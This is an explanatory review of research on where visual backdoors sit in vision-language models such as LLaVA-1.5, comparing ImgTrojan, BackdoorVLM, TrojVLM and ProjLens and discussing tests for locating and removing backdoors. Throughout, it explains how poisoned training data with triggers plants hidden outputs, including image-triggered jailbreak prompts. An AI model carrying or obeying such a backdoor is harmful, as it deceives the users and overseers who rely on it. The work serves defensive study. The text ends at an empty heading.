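# Where visual backdoors reside in vision-language models: vision encoder, projector or language backbone

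## How a vision-language assistant is built and how a backdoor's location is tested

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question or instruction, and writes an answer. It typically has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those lists into a form the language backbone accepts. The backbone, a large language model, processes them with the text and writes the answer.

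A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in such a model during training. The model handles ordinary images normally, but when an image contains a particular trigger (a patch of noise, a faint overlay, a painting style), it produces an output the attacker chose. Researchers have planted visual backdoors by training each of the three parts, alone or in combination, and they disagree about where the backdoor resides. The location matters to defenders because a backdoor known to depend on a projector of 21 million weights leaves them far less to search than a full model of seven billion.

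### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the experimental work uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide. It then processes them through 24 layers, which combine information across squares. The encoder outputs one vector per square, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives this output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

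The language backbone cannot use these vectors directly, because it expects word embeddings, the longer vectors by which a language model represents words. Bridging that gap is the projector's job. The first LLaVA model, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, did it with a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 has two layers with a smooth nonlinear function called GELU between them, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) sets out. For one image vector z, the projector computes

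h = W₂ · GELU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are lists of offsets. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the vector grows from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 in the first layer and stays at 4,096 in the second. The result h is a visual token, and it has the same length as a word embedding in Vicuna-7B, the backbone. The projector applies this one formula to each of the 576 vectors separately. It therefore cannot compare one region of the image with another; only the encoder and the backbone can do that.

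The 576 visual tokens then join the user's text tokens in a single sequence. The backbone's 32 layers process that sequence through attention, which lets each position draw information from others, and the model generates its answer one token at a time.

The projector's size follows from the formula:

- W₁ has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights.
- W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.
- b₁ and b₂ together have 8,192.

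The projector has 20,979,712 parameters in total, matching the count in *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025). *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.06 billion weights for the full model and 324 million for the encoder and projector together. The projector therefore holds about 0.3% of the model, the encoder roughly 4%, and the backbone nearly all the rest.

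### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The usual way to plant a backdoor is through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attacker takes some ordinary training examples, each an image with a question and an answer, adds the trigger to the image and changes the answer. Yang and colleagues, for instance, use the phrase "you have been hacked lol", which either replaces the original caption or sits inside it. The altered examples go into the training set with the clean ones, and training lowers a loss with two terms:

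loss = average of −log p(y | I, x) over clean examples + λ × average of −log p(y\* | T(I), x) over poisoned examples

In this formula, I is the image, x the text, y the correct answer, T(I) the image with its trigger and y\* the attacker's answer. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that tests many attacks the same way, distinguishes attackers who can only add examples to the training data, and so must use the standard loss, where λ = 1, from those who run the training and can change λ or add further terms.

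A part is frozen if training doesn't change its weights. Frozen parts still affect what the other parts learn. For example, if only the projector is trained, the training signal passes backward through the frozen backbone and pushes the projector towards producing visual tokens that this particular backbone will turn into the attacker's phrase.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 generated texts, of which 999 contain the target text, for a rate of 0.999. Papers define success differently. Yang and colleagues use 512 test images per setting and look for the target phrase anywhere in the output, ignoring capitalization. *BackdoorVLM* requires an exact match for a planted refusal and, for a planted suffix, an output that ends with the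 exact phrase.

The same count is also needed on images without the trigger, since a model that always produced the phrase would also score 100%. In one experiment, for example, Lyu trained a captioning model with the ordinary loss on 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned examples drawn from a different source than the model's original data. The target text then appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images and 62.7% of captions for clean ones.

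Clean utility is how well the model performs its ordinary tasks on images without a trigger. For captions, the common measure is CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human-written captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. For questions about images, it is the VQA score, which is highest when at least three human annotators gave the same answer as the model. CIDEr needs a careful baseline because it is sensitive to style. In *BackdoorVLM*, Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6 before fine-tuning and, in most of the tests, around 137 or 138 after fine-tuning at a poison rate of about 1%. The score rose because fine-tuning on short captions taught the model to write the kind of caption that scores well on CIDEr. A repaired model is therefore best compared with one that had the same fine-tuning without the poison.

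Poison rates can also be compared only when they are calculated the same way. *BackdoorVLM* describes 1,000 poisoned examples added to 20,000 clean ones as a rate of about 5%. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoors in the projector, likewise divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, and uses a rate of 10%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune on 3,000 examples, of which 1,500 are poisoned, a rate of 50% of the whole set or 100% by the *ProjLens* definition.

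### Which part attackers train, and why it is so often the projector

*BackdoorVLM* lists ten published attacks with the components that each one trains. Grouped by component, they look like this:

| Component trained | Attacks with an image trigger | Attacks with an image and a text trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | BadVision | none |
| Projector or other connecting layers | TrojVLM, VLOOD | VL-Trojan, CBA, MABA |
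| Projector and language backbone | ImgTrojan, Shadowcast, BadVLMDriver | none |
| All three | BadToken | none |

The second row covers several kinds of component. LLaVA's projector is a pair of matrices, but Lyu's attacks TrojVLM and VLOOD train a Q-Former, a small transformer that does the same job in BLIP-2 and condenses the image into 32 tokens. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues, who designed MABA, train what they call cross-modality fusion layers. Their main victim is OpenFlamingo, which belongs to a family of models that feed image features into the backbone through extra attention layers. In the newer Qwen3-VL, which Yang and colleagues also test, the trainable connection includes layers that inject visual information partway up the backbone. "Only the projector" can thus mean a single module in front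 of the language model or a set of entry points inside it.

Lyu trains only the connecting layers and freezes the encoder and backbone for efficiency, which is one reason to choose this setup. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), the notes to a conference tutorial, reports that training the projection alone was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though it took longer.

The other reason is the risk of detection. The encoder and backbone are usually public, so anyone can download the official versions and compare them with the corresponding parts of a suspect model, either weight by weight or by checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who changed those weights would be easy to catch, so they let the attacker change only the parts that a customer expects to be changed, such as the projector or LoRA modules (small trainable matrices added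 to otherwise frozen weights for fine-tuning). Yang and colleagues confine the attacker to the projector in their main experiments for the same reason.

The argument is sound for a service that promises to adjust only the projector, but it is much weaker elsewhere. Ordinary LLaVA training has two stages, and the tutorial notes describe the second as updating the projection and the language model together. *BackdoorVLM* calls this arrangement, with the encoder frozen, common practice in visual instruction tuning. A customer who orders such training expects the backbone to differ from the official file. The comparison will show changes throughout the backbone whether or not a backdoor is present, so the changes alone do not reveal their purpose.

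Confining the changes to the projector is therefore an assumption about which attackers could escape notice, not evidence about where backdoors settle. A study that makes this assumption will find the altered weights in the projector because it allowed no changes elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "reside"

Some of the disagreement over location comes from a word that covers three different facts.

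"The backdoor resides in the projector" may mean that the projector's weights changed during the poisoned training. One can check this either by reading the training script or by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. But most of the change may be unrelated to the trigger, since the same training also taught the model its task.

It may also mean that the backdoor needs those changes, so that undoing them while keeping everything else stops the trigger from working. Every backdoor in these models trivially needs the language backbone, because the backbone writes the attacker's sentence just as it writes every other sentence. It is therefore more useful to find out which differences between the poisoned model and a clean one the backdoor depends on.

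The claim may also be about where in the computation a triggered image starts to look different from a clean one, which can be far from any altered weight. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only LLaVA's projector, but they found clear signs of the backdoor in the middle layers of the backbone, whose weights were still the official ones. In those layers, the visual tokens that carried the trigger drew attention away from the user's text. It is therefore correct to place this backdoor in the projector, where the weights changed, or in the language model, where the effect shows. A defender could act on either location.

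### The tests

Training one part of the model with the others frozen shows whether that part alone is enough for a backdoor. *ImgTrojan*, which uses a whole picture as its trigger, varied which part was trained. *BackdoorVLM* ran a broader version of this test on LLaVA-1.5, with a small square of noise as the trigger, a fixed refusal as the target output and a poison rate of 5%. Training the vision encoder alone gave an attack success rate of 99.8%, and training the language backbone alone gave 99.6%. These results show that either part can hold a backdoor, but not where the backdoor would have gone if training could have changed every part.

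A failed attack is limited evidence that a component resists backdoors, because a stronger attack may succeed. With the backbone and projector both trainable, the same noise square never produced the refusal at a poison rate of about 1%, but it did so 99.3% of the time at 5%. Testing only the lower rate might have suggested that those parts resist this trigger.

Freezing one part of the model while training the rest tests whether a backdoor can form without changing that part. If it can, an attacker doesn't need to alter the frozen part. But training adjusts whichever weights are available, so a backdoor that forms elsewhere when the projector is frozen may still use the projector when it is trained too.

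In a swap test, the experimenter replaces one part of a finished backdoored model with a clean counterpart, leaves the other parts unchanged and measures attack success again. A fall in attack success suggests that the backdoor depended on changes in the replaced part. However, parts trained together adapt to each other, so a replacement projector may feed the backbone tokens that it handles badly, and the attack may then fail only because the model no longer works. The experimenter therefore also has to measure performance on clean inputs. Restoring the part's weights from before fine-tuning removes the task learning together with the poison, while using a part from a model fine-tuned on clean data removes mainly the poison.

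Researchers can also subtract part of what fine-tuning changed inside a component and keep the rest. This is a finer test than swapping the whole component, and it provides evidence about which weights the backdoor needs.

Intervening on activations means changing the values a network computes as it processes an image, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gradually made the output's attention to the visual tokens more uniform. When it was completely uniform, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the image and the projector was still poisoned. The test identifies a step through which the backdoor's effect must pass, but it does not show which weights the attacker altered. In this case, the step and the altered weights are in different components.

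If an attacker trained only the projector, restoring the projector's original weights recovers the original model exactly. That model was never trained on the trigger, so the backdoor must disappear, along with everything else the fine-tuning taught. Because this would happen whatever the backdoor's mechanism was, the experiment reveals nothing about how the backdoor works.

Two kinds of experiment avoid this problem. One restores only part of the trained component, so the result is not fixed in advance. The other starts with a model in which several components changed. If the encoder, projector and backbone all changed, each can be in its old or new state, which makes eight combinations. Two of these are the original model and the backdoored one, and the other six test where the backdoor resides. Restoring a single component can still mislead, because a backdoor with enough support in two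 components may survive the loss of either one. Showing that it needs neither requires restoring both in the same model.

### Cutting a weight update into pieces

Removing only part of what fine-tuning changed requires a way to divide that change. The division starts from the weight update, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. Here is a matrix small enough to follow by hand.

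```
fine-tuned W         original W₀       weight update ΔW
[ 4.0   4.0 ]    −    [ 1   0 ]    =    [ 3.0    4.0 ]
[ 0.8   0.4 ]         [ 0   1 ]         [ 0.8   −0.6 ]
```

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, in order of size. Each piece responds to one direction of input and pushes the output in one direction. For this update there are two:

```
ΔW  =  5 × [ 1 ] × [ 0.6   0.8 ]   +   1 × [ 0 ] × [ 0.8   −0.6 ]
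           [ 0 ]                           [ 1 ]
```

The singular values, 5 and 1, are the sizes of the pieces. In each piece, the row on the right is the input direction and the column is the output direction. The update maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0), which comes entirely from the large piece, and maps (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1), which comes entirely from the small one.

Now suppose that ordinary images lie along the first input and that the trigger adds something along the second. Subtracting the small piece from the fine-tuned matrix leaves

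```
[ 4   4 ]
[ 0   1 ]
```

This matrix gives exactly the same output as the fine-tuned matrix on the first input and the same output as the original matrix on the second, so it keeps the task learning but no longer responds to the trigger. The discarded piece was also small. Measured by squared singular values, it made up 1/26 of the update, or about 4%.

In a real projector, the update to W₁ has up to 1,024 pieces and the update to W₂ has up to 4,096. The decomposition sorts these pieces by size but doesn't identify their purpose. A backdoor could be in a large piece or a small one, or share several pieces with the task. Yang and colleagues look for the relevant directions by comparing the suspect update with one from clean fine-tuning. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead return individual output channels, meaning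 single rows of a matrix with their offsets, to their original values.

In the small example, the two cuts are the same because the second piece affects only the second row. In a matrix with thousands of rows, one direction usually affects many of them, so the two methods remove different things. Both methods need a random control, and both papers include one. The experimenter removes an equal number of randomly chosen directions, or restores an equal number of randomly chosen channels. If this also disables the backdoor, the fall in attack success does not show that the backdoor depended on the targeted weights in particular.

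## ImgTrojan: unfreezing one part of the model at a time

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of where a backdoor resides. They trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5 on the same poisoned data, found that training the projector alone hardly worked, and concluded that the backdoor probably sits in the language backbone. Later work contradicts their claim about the projector, and their own numbers support only a narrower conclusion.

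### The attack

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Users usually type it, so a text filter can catch it. ImgTrojan uses an image to trigger the prompt instead. The attacker picks a few images from a captioning dataset, leaves their pixels unchanged and replaces each caption with a jailbreak prompt. A model trained on these pairs learns to output the prompt as the caption for those images. The trigger is a whole image from the training set, and the poisoned images share no patch or noise pattern.

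The attack normally takes two rounds of conversation. The user first uploads a poisoned image and asks for a description, and the model outputs the prompt. The user then makes a harmful request, and the model may follow the prompt now in the conversation. In the one-round version, the user sends the image and the harmful request together, so the image has to work without the model first outputting the prompt.

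Tao and colleagues used two well-known prompts, which they call "hypo" and "anti". Hypo has the model answer as a fictional character, and anti has it play the opposite of its usual self. When they typed the prompts into the original LLaVA-1.5-7B along with harmful requests, hypo produced harmful answers 69.2% of the time and anti 48.6%.

The training set had 9,198 images with descriptions written by GPT-4V, and the main experiments poisoned 92 of them, or 1%. The paper often writes this rate as 0.01, which is easy to confuse with 0.01%, the rate when only one image is poisoned. Each image appeared four times per pass through the data, each time with a different wording of the request for a description. ChatGPT labelled the model's answers as harmful or safe, and a manual check of a sample matched about 91% of its labels.

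With 92 poisoned images and the two-round conversation, the anti prompt succeeded 83.5% of the time and the hypo prompt 28.1%. With a single poisoned image, anti succeeded 60.0% of the time and hypo never succeeded. On clean images, caption scores with anti were close to those of a model fine-tuned without poison (CIDEr 7.13 against 6.91), but scores with hypo were somewhat lower (5.67).

### The location test

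In these main experiments, training updated both the projector and the backbone and left the encoder frozen, as in LLaVA's second stage. The code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *ImgTrojan* page, indicate that the training used LoRA. For the location test, Tao and colleagues kept the 1% poison rate and trained either the projector alone or, with the projector frozen, only the first four, middle four or last four of the backbone's 32 layers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

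| Part trained | Hypo, two rounds | Anti, two rounds | Hypo, one round | Anti, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 8.8 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First four backbone layers | 14.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Middle four backbone layers | 62.7 | 65.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Last four backbone layers | 31.6 | 44.9 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| Projector and whole backbone | 28.1 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |

ImgTrojan infers from the projector's low scores that the trojan "cannot be formed at the shared embedding space", the space in which visual tokens enter the backbone. It infers from the higher scores below that the trojan is most likely hidden in the middle of the model or somewhat later, but adds that the exact position might vary with the prompt and the model.

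Training four middle layers of the backbone on visual tokens from an official, unpoisoned projector was enough for the attack to succeed more than 60% of the time with either prompt. Those tokens evidently carried enough detail for the backbone to recognise the poisoned pictures. An attacker who can train the backbone therefore doesn't need to change the projector for this attack.

### Did the projector fail?

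The 22.3% success rate may not indicate even a weak backdoor, because some harmful answers would have occurred anyway. When harmful requests came with no jailbreak prompt or trigger, ChatGPT labelled as harmful 21.6% of the original model's answers and 8.8% of those from the model fine-tuned on clean captions. The projector-only result for anti is close to the original model's rate, and the result for hypo is the same as the clean-caption model's.

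It's unclear whether anti should be compared with the clean fine-tuned model (8.8%) or the original model (21.6%). The clean fine-tuned model had the same kind of training data, but a projector-only run leaves the backbone as it was in the original model. The best control would have been a projector trained alone on the clean captions and tested in the same two-round conversation, but the paper doesn't report one.

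Tao and colleagues also rescored their main experiments with Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text. It labelled only 0.9% of the original model's answers to plain requests as harmful, whereas ChatGPT had labelled 21.6%. A ChatGPT score of around 20% may therefore reflect very little jailbreaking. The location figures come from ChatGPT, so both projector-only results can reasonably be read as failures.

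The projector failed here, but it can hold a backdoor, since *ProjLens* later succeeded with projector-only poisoning. ImgTrojan's task was hard for the projector. Working on one image vector at a time, it had to make 92 unrelated pictures stand out from about 9,100 others and get a frozen backbone to recite a particular passage of text. *ProjLens* may have succeeded because all its poisoned images for a given attack shared one visible kind of trigger and its poison rate was ten times as high.

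The training settings may also have limited how much the projector learned. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025), a study of safety training, lists LoRA settings for LLaVA-1.5 meant to match the official ones. The projector's learning rate is 0.00002, a tenth of the backbone's. The ImgTrojan paper doesn't report its learning rates, but if it used a similar ratio, the projector learned slowly in the one run that trained it alone. The projector was also by far the smallest part tested. Four backbone layers hold about 800 million weights, some forty times as many as the projector, although LoRA trains only a much smaller set of added weights.

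ImgTrojan's location results count only the harmful answers at the end of the attack. In the two-round version, the image must first make the model recite the prompt, and the model must then obey it. A projector that learned the first step perfectly would still depend on an unchanged backbone for the second.

The original backbone often obeyed these prompts when a user typed them, but it may respond differently to a prompt it produced itself. ImgTrojan raises this possibility for another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, whose input format marks who wrote each message. On harmful requests chosen because the typed prompts always worked, the poisoned images succeeded only 30.1% of the time with hypo and 23.1% with anti. Counting how often each partly trained LLaVA recited the prompt would have shown whether the projector failed at the first step or the backbone refused at the second.

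### Why the highest score does not give the location

In the hypo results, training only the middle four layers gave a success rate of 62.7%, more than twice the 28.1% from training the projector and the whole backbone. The larger run could have made the same changes to those four layers and changed nothing else, yet it produced a weaker attack. A part's success rate when trained alone therefore does not measure how much of the backdoor it holds after joint training.

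Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason. Tao and colleagues typed the jailbreak prompts as text into the models poisoned by the standard recipe. In the model poisoned with hypo, the typed hypo prompt worked only 22.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% in the original model. The poisoned image did about as well as the typed prompt, at 28.1%. So the image may have become a good substitute for the prompt while the backbone became less likely to comply with it. Training only four layers may have preserved more of the original compliance, which would explain why 62.7% is so close to the original 69.2%.

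With anti, by contrast, the typed prompt's success rate rose from 48.6% in the original model to 81.2% in the poisoned one. Some of the backbone's advantage over the projector could therefore come from learning to obey the prompt more readily, which a frozen backbone cannot do, rather than from learning to connect the prompt to a picture.

ImgTrojan reports that further training the poisoned models on 10,000 clean instruction examples raised hypo's success rate by 11.5 percentage points in two-round conversations and 28 points in one-round conversations. The paper suggests that the extra training made the model more conversational and less likely to refuse.

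Training a few layers sometimes works better than training all of them. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted image classifiers to new data by training one block of layers at a time. For corrupted images, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average. When the labels had changed instead, training the last layer worked best. They attribute this to the risk that training more weights on a small dataset can erase useful information from earlier training. The best block to train therefore depends on what the network must learn and what it must retain. For ImgTrojan, the backbone must learn new captions but remain susceptible to the prompt.

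The ranking of the layers also changes with the form of the conversation. In one round, the middle layers scored 5.1% and 5.4%, compared with 15.6% and 17.1% for the last layers. With anti, even the first four layers scored higher than the middle four. None of the one-round scores exceeded the original model's 21.6% for plain requests, so these differences may mean little. But they don't suggest that the backdoor resides in the middle layers, and the two-round results by themselves show only which layers best learned that version of the attack.

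The larger differences are not entirely reliable either. For anti at the 1% poison rate, the standard recipe's success rate was 44.6% by Llama Guard's labels and 83.5% by ChatGPT's. That 39-point gap is twice the gap between the standard recipe and the middle layers in the location table. The two judges' labels also show opposite effects of adding poison. As the number of poisoned images rose from one to 92, success with anti fell from 80.0% to 44.6% by Llama Guard's labels but rose from 60.0% to 83.5% by ChatGPT's.

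### Learning in one place and residing there

Even if all these measurements were exact, they would still describe five different models, each trained separately under its own restrictions. In the model trained by the standard recipe, the same behaviour could depend on the middle layers, on changes spread across all 32, or on a combination of the backbone and projector.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case of this problem in a text-only language model. They tried to make the model's answers more truthful by changing the output of a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. They chose the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Training an edit at those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model, but edits trained at 16 randomly chosen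 heads often worked just as well, so the first result didn't show that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each sufficient, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

Their result bears most directly on ImgTrojan's successes. Four middle layers can learn the attack, but so can the last four, to a lesser extent, and with anti the first four can as well. The differences between the runs still give some indication of which layers are easy for an attacker to train, but not of which layers a defender should repair in a model where all of them changed.

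*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar separation for stored facts. It compared the layers where a standard tracing method located a fact with the layers where an edit could best replace it, and found that the tracing results did not help identify which layer to edit. An unfreezing experiment measures where training can most easily change a network's behaviour, which is a different property from where the network stores something.

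Finding out where the standard recipe put the backdoor would have required a swap test on the finished model, such as replacing its middle four layers with those from a model fine-tuned on clean captions. ImgTrojan does not include such a test.

The location test also covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B and gives one score per condition, with no measure of variation between runs. Its ordering of layers, found with two prompts and 92 pictures, might not hold on the 13B version, where the attack behaved differently. With nine poisoned images, the anti prompt succeeded 61.4% of the time on the 7B model and 27.3% on the 13B, while the hypo prompt went from 0.0% to 22.2%. The encoder was frozen in every run, so the experiment could not have detected a backdoor there. *BackdoorVLM* later found that training the encoder alone was enough to implant a backdoor with a different trigger.

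## ProjLens: a backdoor planted in the projector alone

Six months after ImgTrojan appeared, *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that trained only the Q-Former of BLIP-2, that model's counterpart to the projector. The trigger was a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the image. It made the model insert a target word, sentence or web address into an otherwise accurate caption or answer. The target text appeared for 97.5% to 99.7% of triggered images across three captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets.

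The attack included an extra loss term that keeps each predicted word close in meaning to the intended one, but removing this term lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. At a poison rate of 5%, the lowest rate tested, the attack still succeeded about 97% of the time. Patch size mattered more, with a success rate for captions of 83% with a 10-pixel patch and 66% with a 5-pixel patch.

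Lyu and colleagues also set all of an image's vectors to zero except the 1% that contained the trigger, and the model still produced the target text.

A Q-Former, however, is more capable than LLaVA's projector, because its attention can combine information from different squares of the image. *ProjLens*, published in April 2026, tested LLaVA, which Lyu and colleagues had not done.

### Four backdoors in LLaVA's projector

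*ProjLens* trained all the projector's weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, without LoRA, and froze the encoder and backbone. It planted four backdoors, each in a separate model, using the ordinary loss and a poison rate of 10%.

| Backdoor | Training data | Trigger | Target output | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Questions about images | Faint noise over the whole image | A fixed refusal of 18 words | 91.8% |
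| Inserted phrase | Captions | Green patch, 14 by 14 pixels, in a fixed place | The normal caption, then "Bad model with backdoor injection." | 98.3% |
| Wrong caption | Captions | Red prohibition sign in a random place | "A pink elephant flying in the sky." | 97.0% |
| Jailbreak | Harmful requests with images | Oil-painting style | An answer that begins "Sure, here is a response regarding" | 82.0% |

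The original model produced none of these outputs for the same triggered images. Changing the projector's 21 million weights is therefore enough to make an unchanged backbone output a sentence the attacker chose in response to several kinds of visual pattern.

The models also learned their ordinary tasks. Accuracy on clean questions, for instance, rose from 57.9% to 66.7%. To check for wider damage, *ProjLens* used MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, and POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. The first three models stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's scores on both. The jailbreak model fell from 24.3% to 17.7% on MathVista and from 80.2% to 62.5% on POPE. The paper's conclusion that projector training preserves general ability therefore holds for only three of its four models.

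The backdoor may not have caused that damage. In the jailbreak experiment, the share of harmless answers on clean images rose from 25.0% to 99.2%, so the clean examples evidently taught the model to refuse harmful requests. A model trained to refuse may also do worse on harmless questions. Fine-tuning a projector on the same clean examples without the poison would have separated the effect of the backdoor from that of the clean examples, but *ProjLens* reports no such control, here or in its later analyses.

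The 25.0% figure means that the original model already gave harmful answers to 75% of the jailbreak requests without any trigger, yet its attack success rate is listed as zero. The rate therefore appears to count answers that begin with the attacker's fixed opening words, not all harmful answers. The projector had to produce refusals for ordinary images and the fixed opening for painted ones. It did not have to overcome a backbone that refuses, because the frozen backbone already complied with most of the requests.

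### Two failed triggers and the trigger probe

Two other triggers failed to produce the refusal reliably. A 7-by-7-pixel green patch worked 1.5% of the time, and weak noise confined to a 14-by-14-pixel square worked 7.65% of the time. The 14-pixel green patch had succeeded, but its target was the inserted phrase, so size may not be the only reason the 7-pixel patch failed.

To explain these results, *ProjLens* trained a probe, a small three-layer network that predicts from the projector's output whether an image contains the trigger. It made a triggered copy of each clean image, ran both versions through the poisoned projector, and averaged each version's 576 visual tokens into a single vector for the probe to classify.

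In the table, precision is the share of images labelled as triggered that really were, and recall is the share of triggered images that the probe detected. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages.

| Backdoor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 82.3 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Inserted phrase | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 98.3 |
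| Wrong caption | 70.1 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 97.0 |
| Jailbreak | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 82.0 |
| Refusal, small patch | 63.0 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| Refusal, local noise | 46.9 | 69.9 | 56.1 | 7.65 |

*ProjLens* reports a "decisive positive correlation" between the probe's score and attack success, and concludes that a backdoor needs a separable trigger feature. But the correlation comes entirely from the two backdoors that failed. Among the four that worked, the jailbreak has the highest probe score and the lowest attack success, while the wrong-caption backdoor works 97.0% of the time despite having the lowest probe score. The probe's F1 of 71.0 on the wrong-caption backdoor is not far above the 66.7 that a classifier would get by labelling every image as triggered, assuming equal numbers of triggered and clean images.

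Averaging the tokens may explain some of the low scores. If a patch changes one token, the average changes by only 1/576 as much. Differences in image content affect many tokens, so averaging shrinks them much less. A patch could therefore be obvious in one token and almost undetectable in the average. The backbone doesn't have this problem, because its attention can draw on a single token.

The probe reached 82.1 on the 14-pixel patch, so averaging doesn't always hide a patch. The encoder's attention may have spread traces of that patch across many squares, or training may have amplified the tokens it touched. The 7-pixel patch may still have left a trace in the projector's output despite its score of 19.4, and probing each token separately would be a better test. *TrojVLM* shows, in a different model, that a frozen encoder can pass on a trigger as small as a 5-pixel patch.

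*ProjLens* ran the probe only on poisoned projectors, so it's unclear whether poisoning made the triggers separable. An oil-painting style, for example, is probably easy to detect in the output of the official projector too. The projector computes everything from the encoder's vectors, so it can strengthen or weaken the information they contain about the trigger, or convert it into a form that affects the backbone, but it cannot add to it. Running the same probe before and after poisoning would have shown how much poisoning changed the triggers' separability.

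### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

*ProjLens* next applied singular value decomposition to the projector's weight update. In the second matrix, W₂, the largest component made up less than half of the update for the jailbreak and about 20% for the other backdoors, measured by squared singular values. The paper describes the update as diffuse and calls it paradoxical that a few components still control the backdoor.

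The update is more concentrated than that suggests. It can have up to 4,096 components, and if all were equal, each would hold about 0.024% of the total. A component with 20% is about 800 times that size, so it is not so surprising that removing it has a large effect.

*ProjLens* also looked for neurons devoted to the trigger among the 4,096 units between the projector's two layers. It measured each unit's average activation and how often the activation was positive, on both clean and triggered images. For the refusal backdoor, the distributions of these values across the units were almost identical for clean and triggered images, and the paper concludes that there are no "bad neurons".

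This comparison could reveal a large group of units that respond only to the trigger, but it could easily miss a small group, because ten unusual units would barely change a curve drawn from 4,096. The curve could also stay the same if some units became more active and others less. Comparing each unit's activity on clean and triggered images would be more sensitive.

#### Removing the largest components

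The more informative experiments changed the weights. In the first, *ProjLens* subtracted the largest components of the update from one of the projector's two matrices and left the other poisoned.

| Backdoor and score | Matrix cut | None removed | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, accuracy (%) | W₁ | 6.0 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| | W₂ | 6.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
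| Inserted phrase, CIDEr | W₁ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | W₂ | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Wrong caption, CIDEr | W₁ | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | W₂ | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Jailbreak, harmless answers (%) | W₁ | 28.9 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| | W₂ | 29.9 | 37.9 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 52.2 |

These scores measure ordinary task performance, apparently on triggered images, rather than attack success. The refusal model answered 66.7% of clean questions correctly, so a score of 6.0% makes sense only if the trigger was present and the model was refusing nearly every time. A higher score means the model was answering normally again on triggered images.

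Removing one component from W₂ or two from W₁ was clearly enough to suppress the refusal. A refusal earns no credit, so an accuracy of 65.6% means the model refused at most 34.4% of the time. The actual rate was probably much lower, because 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy on clean images.

For the jailbreak, removing one component from W₁ raised the share of harmless answers from 28.9% to 86.9%, but removing components from W₂ never raised it above 53.3%. Removing more components from W₁ made the model less safe, probably because those components also held the refusals the model had learned from the clean examples.

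Removal worked less well for the wrong caption. The best score was 0.42, compared with 0.95 for the same model on clean images and 0.80 for the original model.

The result for the inserted phrase is hard to interpret. On clean images, the fine-tuned model scored 0.92 and the original model 0.24. Cuts to W₂ lowered the score on triggered images from 0.37 to 0.31. After these cuts, the model may still have inserted the phrase, or it may have lost both the phrase and the caption style it had learned. Counting how often the phrase appeared would have distinguished these cases.

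The paper reports no scores for clean images after removal and no control in which random components were removed. Other researchers have since tried the method on published attacks, with equally mixed results. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it while also discarding some visual tokens to save computation. The method reduced the success rate of a simple patch attack from 100% to 0% but left that of TrojVLM, retrained in LLaVA's projector, at 90%.

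#### Rebuilding the backdoor

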